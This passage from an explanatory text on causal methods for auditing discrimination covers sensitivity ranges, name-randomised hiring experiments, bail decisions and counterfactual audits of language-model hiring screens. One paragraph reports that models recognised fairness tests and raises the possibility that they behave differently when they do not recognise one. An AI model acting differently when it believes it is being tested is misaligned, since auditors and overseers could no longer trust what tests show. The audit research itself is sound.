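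In a test of this method on the German credit file of 1,000 applicants, approval rates for men and women differed by 8.7 points, while the direct path from sex to the decision changed 20.4% of decisions. The lower limit was never below 17.2% at any of the strengths tested. In a separate simulation with known discrimination, the correct graph gave 43%, but leaving out the arrow from sex to the decision reduced this to 1.2%.

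That last result is the main weakness of the proposal. A range that allows for hidden confounding does not allow for errors in the graph, which the institution draws. An outside reviewer should therefore be able to add arrows to the graph, especially the direct one. The levels of confounding in the credit analysis also need an explanation, because they run from 0 to 1.5 on a scale that has no obvious meaning for a bank or a court. Jun and Zincenko raise the same problem about odds.

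In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) propose a Causal Card, a document that records the claim, the graphs considered, the assumptions and omissions, how far the finding changes under plausible alternatives, and what the institution did in response. The card classifies each claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. To illustrate, they used three programs to infer causal graphs from the Adult data. One found both direct and indirect paths from sex to income. Another found a direct path from sex but none from race. The third could confirm only a path from marital status.

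The card would stop people from turning "we found no path in this graph" into "race has no effect". But its three categories have no numerical thresholds, so an institution could call an inconvenient finding assumption-sensitive by proposing enough alternatives. A numerical result such as "the range reaches zero at Λ = 1.5" is harder to make vague. A useful rule would combine the card with such results. It would require auditors to report the value of Λ at which the verdict changes, the named factors that somebody believes could be that strong, and the whole table of ranges, since reporting only one Λ would let whoever chooses it determine the verdict.

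### Do wide ranges let discriminating firms escape?

A lawyer for the firm could use any of these methods to argue that the evidence is inconclusive, because the range of possible effects always includes zero if enough confounding is assumed. A rule that punishes only proven effects would therefore let nearly every firm escape punishment. It would also reward poor record-keeping, since auditors get wider ranges when a firm records less about its applicants.

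This objection is right about such a rule, but the rule's mistake is to treat an unsettled result as an acquittal. At Λ = 2, the range for the hiring file includes both zero and an effect of −40 points, twice the observed gap, so it does not clear the firm. Equal hiring rates would not clear it either. If a firm hired 50% of men and 50% of women, a hidden trait 1.25 times as common in one sex could conceal an effect of 10 points. Zanna and colleagues make the same point about failed attempts to show unfairness, and add that uncertainty about serious harm can justify precaution.

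Uncertainty about the effect has to count against one side, and the law can decide which. EU law, for example, can shift the burden of proof to the employer. Sensitivity analysis makes the argument between the auditor and the firm more precise. The auditor can tell the firm that an innocent explanation requires a factor that is at least 1.5 times as common among women and very strongly affects hiring. If the firm replies that the urgency of vacancies explains the gap, it should know which vacancies were urgent, and the auditor can adjust for that. If the firm kept no such records but easily could have, a regulator can reasonably count that against it.

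Reporting only the observed gap would not solve the problem. A regulator who treated the gap in the hiring file as proof of discrimination against men might order a firm that already favours men to hire more of them.

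## Experiments, natural experiments and new measurements

An auditor whose records do not determine an effect can look for better data. Randomising a variable removes every edge into it, including the bidirected ones, because only a coin toss now sets its value. Nobody can randomise applicants' sex. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that we cannot go back in time to change it, and that doing so would be unethical even if it were possible. But there are other methods, which answer different questions. An experimenter can randomise what an employer believes about an applicant, courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and an auditor can run the same application through a computer program as often as they like.

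### Applications with random names

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious applications to real vacancies and choose the name on each one at random. Let A be the applicant's race as the employer perceives it. If ordinary hiring records omit something like the cover letters, A and the decision form a bow. In the experiment, the letter is independent of the name, so P(y | do(a)) is the share of applications with names that signal race a that get a reply.

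In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies and subsidiaries. They aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per vacancy. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90% of people with that name were of one race. The researchers assigned work history, age and other details at random, independently of the name.

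Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for the other details, the difference was 2.1 percentage points. This gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

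Even 1,000 applications give an imprecise estimate of the racial gap in replies at a single company. If about 24% of applicants get a reply, the gap between 500 applicants of each race has a standard error of about 2.7 points, or somewhat less because applications to the same vacancy tend to succeed or fail together. Kline and colleagues therefore used the results for all the companies to judge which individual gaps were unlikely to be due to chance. They identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black names and expected about one of the 23 to be a mistake. This is precise enough for a regulator choosing which firms to investigate.

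A name may also suggest how rich or educated an applicant's family is. Kline and colleagues checked whether employers treated different first names of the same race and sex differently. They found no significant differences and concluded that the names mainly conveyed race and sex. This is good evidence that a few unusual names did not produce the result, but the comparison would not reveal a problem if employers associate all distinctively Black names with poverty. Whether employers are responding to race or to presumed poverty may not matter in court, since Kline and colleagues expect judges to treat the second reason as a pretext, but it matters more to someone who wants to know why employers discriminate.

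The results also depend on the qualifications the researchers invent. If a firm invites every strong candidate to interview and discriminates only among weaker ones, an experiment with strong applications will find no discrimination. It will also miss bias that appears only at the interview. And because the researchers give both groups the same qualifications, they learn nothing about how race affects people's chances of obtaining them. An auditor investigating past decisions may not be able to rely on a new experiment, because the firm may have changed its behaviour since then.

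### Judges assigned almost at random

Researchers cannot send fictitious defendants to bail hearings, so Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the rotating schedule by which New York City assigns judges to hearings. Their data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. Before trial, 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants were free. Among cases in the same court at the same time, the gap was 6.8 percentage points.

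The schedule randomises the judge but not the defendant's race, so it does not remove a bidirected edge between race and release. Arnold and colleagues therefore ask whether judges release equally risky white and Black defendants at the same rate, which does not require removing that edge. The legal purpose of bail is to release most people while limiting missed court dates and new crimes. Let U be 1 for a defendant who would miss court or be rearrested if released, and 0 otherwise. Nobody can observe U for detained defendants.

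Suppose a judge hears the cases of 100 white and 100 Black defendants:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 78 | 69 |
| Released, with later misconduct | 15 | 18 |
| Released, without later misconduct | 63 | 51 |

If we knew that 30% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants had U = 1, we could work out how the judge treats people with the same risk. Among defendants with U = 0, the judge released 63 of the 70 white defendants (90%) and 51 of the 60 Black defendants (85%). Among those with U = 1, the judge released 15 of the 30 white defendants (50%) and 18 of the 40 Black defendants (45%). The disparity is 5 points at each level of risk, and the other 4 points of the observed gap come from the difference in risk between the groups.

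If a judge released everyone, we could measure the two risks from that judge's cases, because all judges get similar defendants. No judge does, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolate from the most lenient ones. Suppose judges who release 80% of Black defendants see misconduct in 32% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 36%. A straight line through these points reaches 40% for a judge who releases everyone. We can also bound the risk without assuming a line. When a judge releases 90 of 100 Black defendants, 36% of the 90, or 32.4 on average, commit misconduct. Anywhere from none to all of the ten detained defendants might have done so if released, so the risk is between 32.4% and 42.4%.

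In the New York data, the most flexible extrapolation gave risks of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants. With those estimates, the disparity at equal risk was 4.2 points, or 62% of the 6.8-point gap. Two other extrapolations gave 5.4 points. Bounds based on a release rate of 90% gave a range of 4 to 7 points, so the main conclusion does not depend on the choice of extrapolation. By the most cautious estimate, 87% of judges treated Black defendants worse than white defendants with the same risk.

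The method assumes that judges influence misconduct only by deciding whom to release. This assumption would fail if, for example, paying bail made people more likely to return to court than a simple promise would. Arnold and colleagues cite two studies that found no such effect. A more fundamental limitation is that the measure of risk includes rearrest. If the police arrest Black people for conduct that they overlook in white people, some of the measured difference in risk results from discrimination. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they measure only the discrimination that bail decisions add.

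Their measure can detect disparities that a correspondence experiment would miss, because it compares people with the same risk rather than people with identical files. For example, a judge who relies heavily on criminal records may disadvantage Black defendants without considering race at all. When Arnold and colleagues adjusted for criminal history and the current charge, their estimate fell from 4.2 to 3.5 points.

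### Testing a model by changing its inputs

Suppose a firm uses a computer program to decide whom to interview. An auditor who knows all the program's inputs and has access to it can run it, change only the applicant's sex, and run it again. This carries out do(a) directly. Hidden common causes cannot bias the comparison, because the auditor sets every input. The auditor can also test combinations of inputs that never occur in the records.

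Such a test can even answer some counterfactual questions. No experiment could show whether the firm that tosses a coin for each applicant would have hired a particular rejected woman if she had been a man. But if a program makes the decision, the coin toss is a random number, so the auditor can run the program with her listed as a woman and then as a man, using the same number both times, and compare the decisions.

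*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models in this way, with 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. The average gap was therefore 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points, but the name changed the decision in 5.8% of pairs. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, favoured Black names by 3.0 percentage points on average, and the name changed its decision in 15% of pairs.

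These percentages probably overstate the influence of race on individual decisions. Two white names might also lead to different decisions, and language models do not always give the same answer twice, even at settings meant to remove randomness. An auditor should therefore run the same test with pairs of names associated with the same race and compare the results.

### What experiments on language models have found

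Nine of the 13 later models in that study significantly favoured Black names, and none significantly favoured white names. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for either race or sex. The racial gap in GPT-3.5-turbo was about the same size as the gap among human employers, which Kline and colleagues put at 2.1 points in their main estimate. Gao and colleagues say the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo was larger, but they give the Kline figure as 1.6 points.

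The results depend on what else the prompt contains. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with simple tests in which instructions against bias worked well. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, despite the same instructions against bias. As with human managers, removing names is not enough to prevent unequal treatment, because models also treated unnamed applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, differently from those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

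More recent models did better in a September 2026 study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. The gap in shortlisting was −0.2 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.2. When the models ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race in that test.

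When the models were given one application under four names, they ranked all four equally, and when asked what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby, so the equal ranks do not prove that they were hiding a preference. But a model might behave differently when it does not recognise a test, so Vohra and Ravikiran also mixed applications of different quality to make the purpose less obvious. Their study had only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision, and its short instructions may not resemble those of a real firm.

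Other outputs can show other biases. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. Every model gave the male versions estimates 1% to 2.8% higher than the female versions, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. However, the versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. For example, the men's might say "decisive" where the women's said "empathetic". With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing the senior expert. Where Keita and colleagues detected this effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and wording accounted for the rest.

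These studies used different models, instructions and outputs, so their results do not contradict one another. But they show that an auditor cannot clear a firm's system by citing a published test of the same model. The auditor needs to test the firm's own version, with its instructions and job descriptions, and repeat the test after every update. Lawsuits may create demand for such tests. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

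### What testing the model leaves open

When an auditor changes the name on a résumé, the education and work history stay the same, so the test cannot show how race or sex influenced them. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) tried to address this with 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations. Based on US population statistics, their education, experience, names and addresses vary with sex and race as they do among real workers. Models scored the résumés, and the researchers estimated how much of any difference in scores came through qualifications and how much through names and addresses. In six of 120 tests, a direct and an indirect effect cancelled out, leaving a total effect close to zero.

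The direct effects they report are hard to interpret. They found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 tests in which the résumé did not state the applicant's race or sex. But a model that sees only a résumé can respond to sex only through something in the résumé. The supposed direct effects must therefore come from details that the analysis omits or groups together, or from errors in estimation. Such errors are likely because first names almost determine sex, so comparing men and women with the same first name comes close to violating positivity.

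The population statistics also cannot show that race caused the differences in education, because family background is associated with both race and education, as it is in the records of past decisions. Yu and colleagues used data on people who already worked in each occupation, and these people may differ from applicants.

Testing a model also doesn't show whether it learned from fair examples. Suppose a firm trains a model on its managers' past ratings, and the managers gave low ratings to people who had taken career breaks. Sex is not an input to the model, so changing it has no effect. Adding a career break lowers the score, and the auditor can measure exactly how much. But the auditor still can't tell whether people who take breaks do worse work or whether the managers were prejudiced against them.

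The auditor needs data on how well people work, but the firm has this only for those it hired. Bail algorithms have the same problem, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull show in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that measuring such an algorithm's discrimination requires four numbers: the average qualification of white and of Black people, and how closely the algorithm's recommendations follow qualification within each group. For bail, being qualified means not being a misconduct risk.

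### Choosing what to record next

An auditor who cannot run an experiment may still be able to measure more variables, and Väänänen and colleagues show how to find which ones would help. They take a graph in which an effect is not identifiable and replace one edge with measured variables. They replace a bidirected edge with the common causes it represents, or an arrow with mediators that carry its whole influence. In the bow graph, measuring the common causes allows back-door adjustment, and measuring the mediators allows front-door adjustment, although front-door adjustment rarely suits an audit for direct discrimination.

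Recording the hidden variables that an edge represents makes the effect identifiable if and only if that edge belongs to every hedge. If some hedge does not contain the edge, that hedge remains after the new data arrive and still prevents identification.

Take the earlier example with a written test, in its unidentifiable version. There were three hidden common causes:

- The test centre was associated with applicants' sex and with their test results.
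- Skill with words affected test results and decisions.
- Motivation affected who had a certificate and the decisions.

The test centre and skill with words connect sex to the decision through the path A ↔ M₂ ↔ Y. Recording either one breaks this path and makes the total effect of sex identifiable. Recording motivation does not, because the path does not depend on it. The auditor should therefore ask the firm where each applicant took the test, which is probably easy to find out, and need not measure motivation.

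Adding one column to the data is not always enough. Suppose childhood neighbourhood connects race with exam results and, separately, parents' wealth connects race with the decision. Exam results and the decision are both children of race in the graph, so either connection alone prevents identification, and the auditor needs to record both factors. If one factor, such as family background, accounted for both connections, recording it would remove both bidirected edges. The method changes only one edge at a time, so it would not find this solution.

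Väänänen and colleagues checked every graph with up to six variables in which the effect of one variable on another was not identifiable. Recording the common causes behind a single bidirected edge made the effect identifiable in 77% of graphs with three variables but only 24% of graphs with six. These percentages give every possible graph equal weight, so they do not measure how often a new column would help in practice. The method also requires the new column to capture all the common causes behind the edge. If the test centres explain only part of the association between sex and test results, the bidirected edge remains.

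### Proxies for a hidden cause

An auditor may be able to recover an effect without recording a hidden cause if the data contain traces of that cause, or proxies. This approach is called proximal causal inference, and Wang Miao, Zhi Geng and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen gave a general proof for it in 2018.

Consider again the 800 applicants of whom the firm hired 40% of the men and 60% of the women. The file omits whether a vacancy was urgent. But suppose it does show whether the department had hired temporary cover and whether the advertisement asked for an immediate start:

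| | Applicants | Department had temporary cover | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, immediate start | 200 | 42% | 49% |
| Men, no immediate start | 200 | 18% | 31% |
| Women, immediate start | 200 | 82% | 69% |
| Women, no immediate start | 200 | 58% | 51% |

Between the two groups of men, the share with temporary cover differs by 24 points and the hiring rate by 18 points, or 0.75 points for each point of cover. The same is true for women. Of all 800 applicants, 50% have cover. If we extend the men's line from 42% to 50%, their hiring rate becomes 49% + 0.75 × 8 = 55%. If we extend the women's line from 58% to 50%, theirs becomes 51% − 0.75 × 8 = 45%. The effect of being a man is therefore +10 points, as at firm 3 in the earlier example.

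This works because temporary cover depends only on urgency. In any group of applicants, the share whose vacancy has cover therefore rises in a straight line with the share who applied for urgent vacancies, and so does the hiring rate for each sex. This lets us use cover to find each sex's hiring rate at the overall mix of vacancies, without knowing how accurately cover indicates urgency. Ordinary adjustment for cover would not be enough. If 90% of urgent vacancies and 10% of the others have cover, which fits these figures, it gives an effect of −3 points, which has the wrong sign.

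The auditor has to make several assumptions in exchange:

- Urgency accounts for all the confounding between sex and the decision.
- Temporary cover is connected with applicants' sex, the advertisement and the decision only through urgency.
- The wording of the advertisement may affect who applies, but among applicants of the same sex it is connected with the decision only through urgency.
- The proxies vary enough to represent the hidden cause. Two yes-or-no proxies can represent a hidden cause with two values, but generally not one with three.

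The estimate can also be imprecise because it extrapolates from small differences between groups. With 800 applicants, the estimated effect of +10 points would have a standard error of about 6 or 7 points, so the auditor could not rule out an effect of zero.

Suitable proxies are harder to find for the hidden causes that matter most in audits for racial discrimination. A postcode and a school's name both reflect parents' wealth, for example, but a lender who sees the postcode may respond to it directly. The postcode would then be linked to the decision in a way that doesn't depend on wealth.

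### Why instruments for race and sex are scarce

An instrument for race or sex would have to influence the attribute, share no hidden common cause with the decision, and affect the decision only through the attribute. The judges in New York are a plausible instrument for release, because a schedule assigns them and they have little other contact with defendants. A similar instrument for race is much harder to find. Parents' race and ancestry influence a person's race, but they are also associated with the family's wealth and neighbourhood, which can affect decisions in other ways.

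An instrument for sex at birth would help little, because chance already determines sex almost completely and the usual difficulty is how men and women are selected into the data. The two websites in the earlier example changed who applied, but not anyone's sex.

More study designs are possible if the cause is the attribute that the decision-maker perceives. In 2006, Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway studied traffic stops in Oakland, California, using the fact that officers find it harder to see a driver's race after dark. They compared stops at the same time of day in seasons when it was light and seasons when it was dark. If officers target Black drivers, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight. Grogger and Ridgeway found little evidence of this. The comparison assumes that the mix of drivers on the road does not change with the light, and it can miss discrimination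 if street lighting lets officers see drivers at night.

Even a valid instrument usually gives only a range for the average effect, unless the auditor assumes that the effect is the same for everyone. Auditors often assume instead that the instrument shifts everyone's perceived attribute in the same direction, if it shifts it at all. They can then estimate an average effect, but only for the people whose perceived attribute the instrument changes.
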